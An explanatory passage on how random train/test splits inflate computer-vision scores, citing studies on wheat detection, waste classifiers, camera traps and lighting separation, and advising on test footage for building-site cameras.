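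Real datasets show the same kind of inflation. In *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026), a wheat-head detector had an average precision of 80.0% on randomly chosen validation images and 61.5% on a separate test set. When the researchers kept related images together, the validation score fell to 70.0%, while the test score barely changed, at 62.5%. This reduced the gap between the two scores from 18.5 to 7.5 percentage points.

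Careful splitting is still uncommon in some fields. *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026) reviewed 30 studies of waste images. Twenty split the images without grouping them, nine did not describe the split, and none kept all pictures of the same physical item together. Wildlife researchers take more care. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) keeps each burst of three to more than ten frames on one side of the split. But grouping bursts is not enough, because a fixed camera can record the same background for months, as *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) points out. That study also tests its model on a separate collection that was not used for training or setting thresholds.

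Testing on later footage removes only some of the inflation in test scores. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) compared three splits for a network that separates surface colour from lighting. The network scored 17.65 decibels (higher is better) with a random split, 17.28 on later frames from the same scenes, and 16.16 on new scenes. Moving to later frames accounted for only a quarter of the total drop because the same materials and lighting continued through each scene.

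Test footage still needs to come from later months than the training images, because building sites change. An employer that will keep using the same cameras needs this footage from its own site, while a vendor that sells to new customers needs it from other sites. For the vendor's test, the number of sites matters more than the number of frames, because ten thousand frames from two building sites give little information about how much accuracy varies between sites.
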